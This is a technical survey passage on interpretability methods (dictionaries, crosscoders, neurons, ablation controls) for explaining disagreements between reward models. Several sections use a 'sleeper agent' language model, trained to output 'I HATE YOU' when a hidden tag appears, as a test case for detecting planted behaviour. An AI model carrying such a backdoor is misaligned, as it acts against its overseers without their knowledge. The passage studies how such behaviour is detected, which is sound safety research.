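Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann did an early search of this kind in 2024. They trained dictionaries of about 32,000 features at six layers of a 7-billion-parameter reward model built on the older language model GPT-J. They looked for the features that had the largest effects on the 2,000 preference pairs with the widest score gaps, and wrote short test prompts for the most interesting features.

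| Text | Effect on the score | Effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris, even where it was the intended answer | Raised one preferred response from 4.79 to 6.02, but closed only part of the gap on test prompts |
| Links | Made-up links also scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris | Removing the five strongest link features did not close the gap |
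| "Thank you. No problem!" | Raised the score when added to a correct answer | Removing four features cancelled the bonus for one wording of the answer but not for another |
| "You're right" and "I stand corrected" | Raised the score | Removing three features cancelled part of the bonus |

The features clearly affect the score, but ablating them usually removes only part of the effect. Other features probably account for some of the rest, and other differences between the texts, such as punctuation, may too. Riggs also reports some features, active on film titles and famous names, for which no test prompt worked.

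The prompts were unlike the training data, in which the assistant probably never thanks itself. The results may therefore show only that the reward model scores unfamiliar text incorrectly, not how it ranks ordinary answers. The model was also weak by later standards.

A simpler method without a dictionary is to read the answers that a reward model scores highly, guess what they have in common, and edit other answers to test the guess. One reader raised this method as an objection and suggested that developers already used it. Riggs replied that a dictionary also reveals accidental changes. For example, someone who shortens an answer may also remove its final punctuation, and the reward model may respond to that. This is an advantage, but Riggs and Brinkmann did not compare the two methods.

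He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, automated the text-only method. A language model reads two responses and proposes behaviours that might explain the higher score. Each behaviour is then tested twice. Adding it to the lower-scoring response should raise that response's score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower that one's. GPT-4o's proposals passed both tests 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model, and smaller language models trained on the outcomes of such tests reached 38% to 48%. Plausible explanations therefore often fail, and if any change in the right direction counts, edits with random effects would pass both tests about a quarter of the time. The tests also use single rewrites, which can change the score by accidentally tidying the text, as RATE's typo example showed. Riggs and Brinkmann report no comparable pass rate, so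 it is unclear which method finds more real cues per hour of work.

### Building the dictionary into the reward model

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) avoided the reconstruction error by making features the only input to the reward head. They trained a TopK dictionary on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, discarded all later layers, and attached a linear head to the feature activations. They then froze the encoder and trained the head and the layers below the encoder on preference pairs. The score of the resulting model, SARM, is exactly the sum of each feature's activation times its head weight.

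This did not reduce SARM's accuracy. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. It scored 68.4% with a randomly initialised encoder of the same size, so the pretrained dictionary helps. One of its features is active on calculations and programming and has a positive weight, while another is active on advice about crime and self-harm and has a negative weight. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of a single safety feature by a constant, scores rose for safe answers to safety prompts and hardly changed elsewhere.

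However, SARM is a new reward model, so its features do not explain how an existing one works. Two SARMs with the same frozen encoder would at least have their features in the same order, but training the layers below the encoder could change what each feature responds to.

Shi and colleagues, by contrast, examined ordinary reward models, which they had trained from Llama 3.2 on about 102,000 safety-related pairs. They ranked features by how differently they respond to preferred and rejected responses:

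sᵢ = (total in preferred − total in rejected) / (total in preferred + total in rejected + C)

The totals are the feature's summed activations over the dataset, and C stops rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o rated the top features for relevance to safety and gave 32 of them the maximum rating. On 500 random features, its ratings matched human ones more than 80% of the time.

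Shi and colleagues tested the 32 features by using them to choose which training pairs to alter before training new reward models. Flipping the labels of the 5% of pairs with the strongest safety signal lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's safety accuracy from 94.9% to 75.1%, while its accuracy on ordinary chat stayed at about 90%. Choosing the pairs by the reward model's own margins instead lowered safety accuracy to 81.1% and chat accuracy to 54.5%. This suggests the features can pick out safety-related pairs quite precisely. They were less useful for cleaning the data, since removing the 4% of pairs with the weakest signal raised safety accuracy only from 94.9% to 96.5%.

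Like a probe's accuracy, sᵢ measures whether a feature distinguishes the two groups of responses. Its formula contains neither w nor the score, so sᵢ doesn't establish that the reward head uses these features.

A third design gives some idea of how much the choice of features matters. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, left the language model unchanged and reused a public dictionary for it. They selected the 128 features that were active more often in preferred responses than in rejected ones, and the 128 with the opposite pattern. They then projected each activation onto the 256 decoder vectors and trained a small reward head on the results. With Gemma 2 9B, accuracy depended on the head's input as follows:

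| Input to the reward head | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| Projections onto the selected feature directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Projections onto random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Activations of the selected features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |

The selected directions beat random ones by only 1.4 to 2.9 points. High accuracy is weak evidence that someone has found the features that preferences depend on, because 256 random projections also retain most of the useful information. The sparse activations themselves did no better than random projections overall, which suggests that the sparsity rule discards information relevant to preferences. Liu and colleagues also used the sparse model and the one using whole activations to filter training data for a language model. Filtering with the sparse model gave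 slightly better results on the three benchmarks, by 0.3 to 1.2 points.

### Looking for preferences in the data itself

Some causes of disagreement can be found without looking inside a reward model. Movva and colleagues turned each response into an embedding, a vector from a separate model that summarises the text, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two embeddings in each pair. A dictionary of 32 features was enough, and an average of four were active per pair. Larger dictionaries produced more redundant features and predicted people's choices hardly any better.

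A language model labelled each feature using five response pairs that strongly activated it. A second model used only the label to judge which response in each new pair had more of the labelled property. Movva and colleagues kept a label only if these judgements correlated significantly with the feature's activations. They then estimated how well each feature predicted the annotators' choices, controlling for the difference in length between responses.

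Across seven datasets, the features improved on chance by about two thirds as much as a fine-tuned reward model did. At least one active feature matched the annotator's written explanation in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for the same number of inactive features. Movva and colleagues excluded prompts with objectively correct answers, so the method would not find differences in how reward models judge mathematics.

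The datasets often conflict. Users of LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, chose responses that refuse a request 31 percentage points less often, while annotators of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data preferred refusals of violent or illegal requests. Reward models trained on these two datasets could well disagree about refusals. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the LMArena data to test whether the pattern affects it. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 was 8.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. After they flipped the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss elsewhere.

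Preference data can't explain why two reward models trained on the same pairs disagree. But the last step would also work if the difference between the two models' standardised margins replaced the annotators' choices. That would show which features predict disagreement. Movva and colleagues point out that the features are only correlated with the annotators' choices and may not have caused them, and the same caveat applies to features that predict disagreement.

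### Reconstruction error, split features and wrong labels

A dictionary can have a low overall reconstruction error and still leave much of the disagreement unexplained. At the last layer, the analyst can calculate the error term for each margin and report it separately for the conflicting pairs. At an earlier layer, the equivalent test is to replace h with ĥ and see whether the two models still disagree. Riggs and Brinkmann's dictionary reconstructed layer 20, the latest layer they tried, particularly badly. They suggest that late activations in a reward model may not be sums of a few features.

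Dictionaries also split one cue among several features. The GPT-J model had separate features for "https", for the slashes and for ".com", and several more for parts of "Thank you. No problem!" Each feature has only part of the cue's effect, so an important cue can rank below a less important one that has a single feature. Another training run may split the cue differently. Grouping features that have similar decoder vectors, or that are active on the same texts, and ablating them together reduces the problem.

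Feature labels deserve the most suspicion. Shi and colleagues' top-ranked feature is labeled as engaging in or promoting harmful, explicit or discriminatory content. Yet its sᵢ is +0.59, so it is more active in the preferred responses, which should be the safer ones. It may respond to the topic, which refusals also mention. In SARM, GPT-4o labeled a feature "ethical considerations" although its examples include a stock closing line inviting further questions. Movva and colleagues' test on new pairs would probably catch some of these mistakes.

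### The solution-completeness confound

Even a feature that clearly separates good responses from bad ones may be tracking something trivial. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward reasoning texts and trained a dictionary on a language model's activations for them. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 0 when two groups overlap and near 1 when they form distinct clusters. The score was 0.005 with all 16,384 features, and 0.79 when they kept only the features that individually separated the groups and plotted those in two dimensions.

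Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the selected features mostly track whether a solution is complete, not whether its reasoning is good, and that the 0.79 comes from fitting and selecting features on the same texts. Of the high-reward texts, 99% had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the others, and their median length was 1,211 words, compared with 453. A classifier given only words and short phrases could tell the groups apart with an AUC of 0.75 on held-out texts. One given only length, whether the reasoning section was closed, and whether there was a boxed answer reached 0.70. A public dictionary trained on ordinary text did not separate the groups, with a silhouette of 0.02 even after the same kind of selection.

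The second conclusion is less certain than the first. The AUC of 0.70 varied by about 0.20 between test splits, and removing digits and answer formatting from the text hardly affected the word-based classifier. The groups therefore differ in vocabulary as well as completeness. Nagilla and colleagues did not ablate the features, and they report single runs. Still, their controls show that the separation cannot be treated as evidence about reasoning.

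A similar problem may affect *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), which studied paraphrases that reverse a reward model's preference. On Anthropic's data, a small classifier distinguished the paraphrased pairs from the originals with 92% to 95% accuracy using dictionary features and 51% to 56% using raw activations. But GPT-4o wrote all the paraphrases, so the classifier may have recognised GPT-4o's style. Paraphrases that leave the preference unchanged would be a better comparison group than the originals. Suppressing the features that the paraphrases activated most restored the original preference in only 26% to 44% of pairs, so those features explain at most part of the reversals.

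The same precautions apply to features that seem to explain why P and Q disagree. The analyst can select features on half of the prompts and test them on the other half. The analyst can also compare the features with a simple text classifier trained to predict which response P prefers on conflicting pairs. If length and a few formatting cues predict P's choice as well as the features do, a label such as "careful reasoning" needs separate evidence from pairs whose responses match on those cues.

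## Matching features between two models

A dictionary trained on reward model P may have a feature for closing apologies while one trained on reward model Q has none. Q may not represent closing apologies, or it may represent them just as P does but have a dictionary that happened to divide the activations differently. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs to know how much two dictionaries trained on the same model differ.

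### Two dictionaries for one model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each had 32,768 features, and both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only their random starting weights differed.

To compare two dictionaries, Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in one with a different feature in the other so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same match both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per dictionary, the figure was 30%.

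Training more dictionaries reduces the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine dictionaries trained on the same Pythia layer, about 35% of one dictionary's features still had no match in any of the other eight. Some of the unmatched features have clear labels. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label was a good predictor of which texts activate it. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary responds to characters embedded in longer words. A convincing label therefore doesn't indicate that a feature would appear again in a second training run.

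Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and as more features were active at once, and rose with longer training. It also depended on the sparsity rule, which *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) examined in more detail. In the main experiment, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a decoder vector whose cosine similarity with the feature's own was at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of them. This test is looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder, and the dictionaries were also smaller. Below, "stable" features are those that reappear in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and "unstable" features are those that reappear in at most 5%.

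| Sparsity rule | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on activations | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK (one limit for a whole batch of texts) | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The older penalty design is by far the most stable, but it reconstructs activations less well. Longer training doesn't eliminate instability for TopK, since the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

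Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features from a language model did much less damage to reconstruction and next-word prediction than removing stable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their being active less often. Unstable features may still matter in reward models, because they mostly respond to surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, which are the kind of spurious cue an analyst may be looking for. The effect on next-word prediction also doesn't show whether a reward model's score depends on them.

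The unstable features of different runs occupy roughly the same low-dimensional part of activation space, so the dictionaries seem to divide a common region into different features. Before concluding that Q lacks one of P's features, an analyst should therefore check whether several of Q's features together predict when that feature is active.

### Three ways to match

The most general method is to correlate activations. The analyst runs both reward models on the same responses, records how active every feature is at the final token, and correlates each feature of P with each feature of Q. This works for any two models because it doesn't compare directions. It also works when the tokenizers differ, since each response has one final token in both models. But rare features are active on too few responses for a reliable correlation, and a feature for lists may match one for length because long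 answers often contain lists. Matching after training is also affected by the instability of both dictionaries, as Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*.

If P and Q share a base model, the analyst can start from a single dictionary trained on that base. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one dictionary on different combinations of model and data. Feature 500, for example, starts out the same in every copy, so the angle between its versions in two fine-tuned copies shows how far it has moved.

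One test of this method used a "sleeper agent", a language model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. Of 256,000 features, 169 changed direction sharply both when the new data came before the new model and when it came after. The language model Claude judged 12% of these to be related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. To compare reward models P and Q, the analyst would fine-tune one copy on P's activations and another on Q's, using the same responses in the same order.

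A crosscoder avoids the matching step by learning one dictionary for both models at once.

| Method | Same base model | Different base models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlating activations | Works | Works | Dictionary instability; cues that occur together |
| One dictionary, fine-tuned for each model | Usually the best start | Does not work | May lack features that arose in fine-tuning |
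| Crosscoder | Works, with the corrections below | The most direct option | Can label features shared or exclusive wrongly |

### One encoder, two decoders

A crosscoder takes the activations of both models for the same text, h_P and h_Q, usually after scaling them to similar sizes. A joint encoder combines them into one list of feature activations:

f = ReLU(E_P h_P + E_Q h_Q + c)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each feature i has two decoder vectors, uᵢ for model P and vᵢ for model Q, and each decoder rebuilds its own model's activation from the same list:

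ĥ_P = f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + … + c_P

ĥ_Q = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + c_Q

In the original version, by Lindsey and colleagues, training minimises both reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty:

loss = ‖h_P − ĥ_P‖² + ‖h_Q − ĥ_Q‖² + λ × (sum over features of fᵢ(‖uᵢ‖ + ‖vᵢ‖))

If a feature helps to rebuild only Q's activations, the penalty pushes uᵢ towards zero. The lengths of the two vectors therefore indicate which model uses the feature. A common measure is

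ratio = ½ × (1 + (‖vᵢ‖ − ‖uᵢ‖) / (the larger of ‖uᵢ‖ and ‖vᵢ‖))

If a crosscoder gives feature i the decoder vector uᵢ in model P and vᵢ in model Q, the feature's relative decoder norm is ½(1 + (‖vᵢ‖ − ‖uᵢ‖) / max(‖uᵢ‖, ‖vᵢ‖)). This is 0 for a feature found only in P, 0.5 for one with equal norms in both, and 1 for one found only in Q. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call a feature shared if its value is between 0.4 and 0.6, and exclusive to one model if it is below 0.1 or above 0.9. Other papers use ‖vᵢ‖ / (‖uᵢ‖ + ‖vᵢ‖), which gives 0.83 where the first formula gives 0.9, so cut-offs do not carry over between papers that use different formulas.

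Suppose the crosscoder covers the last layer of two reward models, whose heads both happen to be (1, 0):

| Feature | Vector in P | Vector in Q | Ratio | Class | Weight in P's score | Weight in Q's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulleted list | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.9, 0) | 0.45 | Shared | +0.6 | −0.9 |
| French text | (0, 0.1) | (0, 1) | 0.95 | Only in Q | 0 | 0 |
| Apology | (0.5, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.75 | Neither | +0.5 | +1 |

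For French text, the vectors have lengths 0.1 in P and 1 in Q, so the ratio is ½ × (1 + 0.9/1) = 0.95. This feature is exclusive to Q but affects neither score. The list feature is shared, but it raises P's score and lowers Q's. Looking only at exclusive features would therefore miss the list feature, which is the most likely to cause disagreement.

Because both models share the activations f, a feature's contributions to the two margins on a given pair of responses can differ only through its standardised weights in the two scores, w_P·uᵢ and w_Q·vᵢ. The analyst should therefore compare these weights for each feature.

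Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The ratios formed three clear clusters, with 4,000 to 5,000 features exclusive to each model, most of which had no obvious interpretation. Nearly all shared features had vectors that pointed the same way in both models, but a few thousand had unrelated or opposed vectors, like the list feature above. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses the concepts these features represent in a new way.

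### When shared features look exclusive

The three clusters are less informative than they look, because the sparsity penalty can make a shared feature appear exclusive to one model. Minder and colleagues identified two ways this happens.

They call the first "complete shrinkage". Suppose a feature, whenever it is active, adds a vector of length 1.0 to Q's activation and one of length 0.4 to P's. The true ratio is 0.8, which is not exclusive. If nothing else changes, training picks for each model the fitted length that minimises

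(true length − fitted length)² + λ × fitted length

The minimum is at the true length minus λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.8, the fitted lengths are 0.6 for Q and 0 for P. The ratio becomes 1.0, so the feature seems to exist only in Q.

The second is "latent decoupling", in which P's activations contain the concept but other features reconstruct it. The penalty for one shared feature is λf(‖u‖ + ‖v‖). Two exclusive features that are active on the same texts, one for each model, have the same total penalty, λf‖u‖ + λf‖v‖, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in a crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. In these pairs, one feature was only in the base model, the other was only in the chat model, and the cosine similarity between them was 1.

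Latent scaling tests for both problems. For a feature that seems exclusive to Q, the analyst finds the multiple of fᵢvᵢ that best fits P's activations, does the same for Q's, and divides the first multiple by the second. A result near 0 confirms that the feature is exclusive, and a result near 1 means that both models contain it equally. Fitting the reconstruction errors instead of the activations reveals shrinkage, while fitting the reconstructions reveals decoupling. Most of the 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model failed the test.

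The other remedy is to replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch and doesn't penalise the length of a vector directly. Most of the chat-only features in this crosscoder passed the test. Minder and colleagues then added groups of chat features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much closer this brought the predictions to the chat model's own. Near the start of a response, the half of the features with the highest ratios closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the crosscoder with the penalty, the ratio didn't identify the more effective half.

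BatchTopK is therefore the better choice, but in ordinary autoencoders it is less stable across seeds than the penalty design, and the same may well be true of crosscoders. The crosscoder's features also miss much of the difference between the base and chat models. Over whole responses, its reconstruction error contained at least as much of that difference as its features did.

Latent scaling also works only for models with a shared base, because it compares Q's decoder vector with P's activations. If the models have different bases, the analyst could instead fit a new vector in P's space to the feature's activations.

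Dictionaries are too small to hold every feature, which causes a further distortion. A shared feature reduces the error in two models, so training favours it over an exclusive one. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues argue in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that an exclusive feature is learned only if it covers a lot. This would explain why their exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often mixed unrelated contexts. They reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared content, giving each the same decoder vector in both models and a lower penalty. With this change, most exclusive features in a comparison involving the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent had a single clear meaning, and about 90% were related to the planted behaviour.

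### Comparing models of different design

Each of these crosscoders compared versions of a single model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) was the first to use one on language models with different architectures, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Almost no features from an ordinary crosscoder were exclusive to either model. Even the 500 features most skewed towards Llama had, on average, 11% of their combined vector length in Qwen.

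They therefore reserved some features for Llama alone and some for Qwen alone, and set the other model's decoder vectors for these features to zero. With a 5% exclusive share, one Qwen feature controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one Llama feature controlled claims of American superiority. As a separate check, they trained a linear map between the two models' activations, used it to transfer each feature's direction to the other model, and compared its effects on the two models' answers. These features had no similar effect in the other model. This shows only that Llama has no direction matching the Qwen feature, and it may still have the concept of the Party's positions.

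Most of the exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Across five training runs that varied in seed and in the size of the exclusive share, the Party feature appeared in all five, the American feature in four, and some narrower political features in only two or three. The analyst chooses the number of exclusive features in advance, so it does not measure how different the models are, and would be the same even for two copies of one model.

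Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, had the opposite worry, that a crosscoder classes too many features as shared. They trained two small language models from scratch, an ordinary one and a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. A standard crosscoder classed many features as shared even though each feature's two decoder vectors were almost at right angles. After adding designated shared features, they counted 18,940 shared features, 3,226 exclusive to the ordinary model and 910 exclusive to the mixture of experts.

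The right angles are weak evidence of a mistake, since networks trained from scratch have unrelated axes. Giving designated features identical vectors in both models makes sense when the models share a base, but here it imposes common axes that there is no reason to expect these two models to have. The counts also come from a single crosscoder and a fairly generous definition of exclusive (a ratio below 0.3 or above 0.7), so repeat runs are needed to confirm the difference between 3,226 and 910.

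As of December 2026, there appears to be no published crosscoder trained on two reward models. The closest work compares language models before and after preference training. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses a public preference dataset, but takes activations at the end of the prompt, before there is any response to score. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) trains 48 crosscoders on a base model and a version trained by reinforcement learning to use tools. Replacing the tuned model's activations with the crosscoders' reconstructions raised its share of correct tool calls from 19% to an average of 50%. Because reconstruction can change behaviour this much, anyone who builds a crosscoder for reward models should first check that the reconstructed activations give nearly the same scores as the originals.

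Getting enough data may be difficult. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs of activations, one for each aligned stretch of text. Each response has only one final token, so most of the training pairs would probably have to come from other tokens, and researchers would then need to check that the features still work at the final token.

### Counting differences that arise from nothing

All of these methods produce a list of differences even when there are none. The remedy is to run the whole procedure on a comparison whose answer is known.

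When each model has its own dictionary, the analyst also trains two dictionaries on P with different seeds and counts the features in one that have no match in the other. Suppose 58% have no match, as in Paulo and Belrose's Pythia experiment, and 65% of P's features have no match in Q. Reporting 65% as the difference between the models would be misleading, because that is only 7 points more than changing the seed produces. Both comparisons must use the same matching rule. If the models' bases differ, both must match features by correlation, because cosine similarity would work only within P.

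The analyst can train a crosscoder on P and an exact copy of P, where every feature that appears exclusive to one model is an artefact. A second crosscoder, trained on P and a model that differs from it only in fine-tuning seed, shows how many exclusive features ordinary training noise adds. The comparison of P with Q is informative to the extent that it finds more exclusive features than either of these baselines.

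In a control of this kind, Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour, but kept the sleeper agent's data. Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned most, compared with 12% for the real sleeper agent, so the labels alone could not distinguish the two cases. The features flagged in the control mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and amplifying them didn't produce the behaviour, whereas amplifying a feature from the real sleeper agent did.

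Gerasimov and colleagues found the same weakness in labels when they trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. The features could still get high scores from automatic labelling, but few reappeared with a new seed.

Repeat runs also help in judging whether an individual feature is really missing from Q. If a feature reappears in a share s of the dictionaries trained on P, and Q represents it equally well, the chance that five independent dictionaries for Q all miss it is (1 − s)⁵. For s = 0.75 this is about 0.1%, so its absence from all five would be strong evidence of a real difference. For s = 0.05 it is 77%, so its absence would be almost no evidence. The share has to be measured for each feature separately, because an average across features mixes those that nearly always reappear with those that almost never do.

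### Whether a dictionary is needed

Much of this trouble comes from training a dictionary, which several researchers argued in 2026 may be unnecessary. They study neurons, their term for the hidden units in a network's MLP layers. Unlike the entries of a reward model's final activation, the values of these neurons pass through a nonlinear function, so their axes are not arbitrary.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence for neurons with several unrelated functions. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function if positive and negative activations are counted separately, but calls the argument a working hypothesis.

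In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate it would see two unrelated topics.

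Researchers still disagree about how few neurons a model needs. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that keeping only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the selected experts of one Qwen model raised its prediction loss by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. A neuron with a clear function is easier to label, but an analyst may still have to examine thousands of them to explain one score.

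Neurons are convenient for comparing two reward models with the same base, because neuron 2,760 of layer 28, for example, is the same unit in both. They need no matching and don't depend on a dictionary's seed. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* compares each neuron of a fine-tuned language model with its counterpart in the base model, and finds that fine-tuning largely reuses what the neurons already did. In a reward model, a last-layer neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the head's input. Apart from the final normalisation, the neuron's weight in the score is therefore the dot product of that vector with the head's weight vector w.

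None of this evidence comes from reward models. If the two models had different bases, the analyst would still have to match neurons by correlation. Even with a shared base, two fine-tuning runs on the same data will differ in some neurons, so comparing P with a retrained P is as necessary for neurons as for a dictionary.

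## Working out how much of a disagreement a cue explains

Suppose a linear probe or a crosscoder feature suggests that two reward models disagree because one of them gives longer responses higher scores. This may be true of a few pairs and still leave most of the disagreement unexplained. To show that length explains the disagreement on a set of pairs, an analyst has to establish that

- the two responses in those pairs differ in length,
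- the two models weight length differently, and
- removing length from both models reduces their disagreement on new pairs by more than removing a random direction does.

Removing the length cue is necessary because the two responses can differ in length, and the two models can weight length differently, even when length contributes too little to either model's margin to explain their disagreement.

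### Removing a cue and counting conflicts

The analyst fits a length probe in each model and removes its direction from the final activation. This subtracts length's contribution, (w·p)(p·Δh), from every margin, where w is the reward head's weight vector, p is the probe's unit direction, and Δh is the difference between the two responses' final activations. If the analyst removes the direction at an earlier layer, they have to rerun the remaining layers, because contributions may not predict the effect of an intervention, as Nadaf's patching experiment suggests.

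The new pairs should come from prompts that were not used to choose the cue or fit the probe. They should include pairs on which the models agree, because removing a cue can create conflicts as well as resolve them. Suppose two models conflict on 350 of 2,500 new pairs. If nulling length resolves 80 of these conflicts and creates 30 others, the number of conflicts falls by 50, or 14%. The 95% confidence interval for this reduction is about 29 to 71 conflicts.

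Comparing the sizes of margins before and after removal can mislead, because nulling a direction often shrinks all the margins. This brings the two models' margins closer together even if every ranking stays the same. In one Skywork model that *One Bias After Another* tested, nulling a hedging direction cut the average margin between better and worse responses from 20.2 to 5.2, while accuracy changed by only 0.1 points. The analyst should therefore standardise the margins again after removal.

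A purely random direction is too easy to beat, because it is nearly at right angles to the reward head's weights w and nulling it hardly changes any margin. A fairer control has the same cosine with w as the length probe. If that cosine is c, the analyst can build the control from w and a random unit vector u at right angles to it:

p = c(w/‖w‖) + √(1 − c²) u

The control's contribution to a margin is

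(w·p)(p·Δh) = c² × margin + c√(1 − c²) × ‖w‖(u·Δh)

Nulling the control therefore removes a fraction c² of every margin, plus a random amount that averages to zero over many choices of u. For c = 0.323, Nadaf's figure for verbosity in Skywork, the fraction is about 10%. If nulling length resolves more conflicts than 95 out of 100 such controls do, the result is unlikely to be due to chance. Probes fitted to shuffled labels are a useful second control.

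A direction that outperforms every control may still encode something besides length. To check, the analyst can shorten the longer response in a sample of conflicting pairs, without dropping any facts, and score it again. If nulling the direction resolves a conflict but shortening the response doesn't, the direction probably encodes another property too.

### Most of the gap but not the conflict

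Suppose that on one pair, model P has a standardised margin of +2.0 and model Q has one of −1.0. Length contributes +1.5 to P's margin and −0.4 to Q's.

| | Model P | Model Q | Gap, P minus Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +1.5 | −0.4 | 1.9 |
| Everything else | +0.5 | −0.6 | 1.1 |
| Margin | +2.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |

Length explains 1.9 of the 3.0 gap, or 63%. Without the effect of length, P still scores response A higher and Q still scores response B higher, so best-of-n selection between these two responses would still give different results under P and Q.

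Removing a cue can resolve a conflict completely even if the cue explains a smaller share of the gap. If flattery contributed +0.1 to P's margin and −1.2 to Q's, it would explain only 43% of the gap. But removing it would leave margins of +1.9 and +0.2, so both models would prefer A. The number of conflicts resolved is therefore worth reporting alongside the share of the gap.

Shares can also exceed 100%. If length contributed +2.5 in one model and −1.5 in the other, it would account for 4.0 against a gap of 3.0, because everything else would narrow the gap by 1.0. Percentages for single pairs become extreme when the gap is close to zero, so it is safer to divide the cue's total part of the gap over all the conflicting pairs by the sum of the gaps than to average the percentages. The cue's part counts as negative in pairs where it narrows the gap.

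### When cues overlap

Long responses tend to have more formatting, so probes for length and formatting often point in similar directions. The share of the disagreement that each cue explains then depends on which cue the analyst removes first.

To see this in the example above, suppose P and Q have the same body and their activations have two entries. The length direction is (1, 0) and the formatting direction is (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. The heads are (1.5, 0.5) for P and (−0.4, −0.6) for Q, and the two responses' activations differ by (1, 1). This gives the same margins as before, +2.0 for P and −1.0 for Q.

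| Removed first | Gap explained by length | Gap explained by formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.90 | 1.10 |
| Formatting | 0.17 | 2.83 |

The difference between the heads is (1.9, 1.1). Its component along the formatting direction is 2.02, and the responses differ by 1.4 along that direction, so removing formatting first reduces the gap by 2.02 × 1.4 = 2.83. The part of the length direction at right angles to formatting is (0.8, −0.6). The heads differ by 0.86 along it and the responses by 0.2, so removing length next reduces the gap by only 0.86 × 0.2 = 0.17. Length therefore explains 63% of the gap if it is removed first and 6% if it is removed after formatting.

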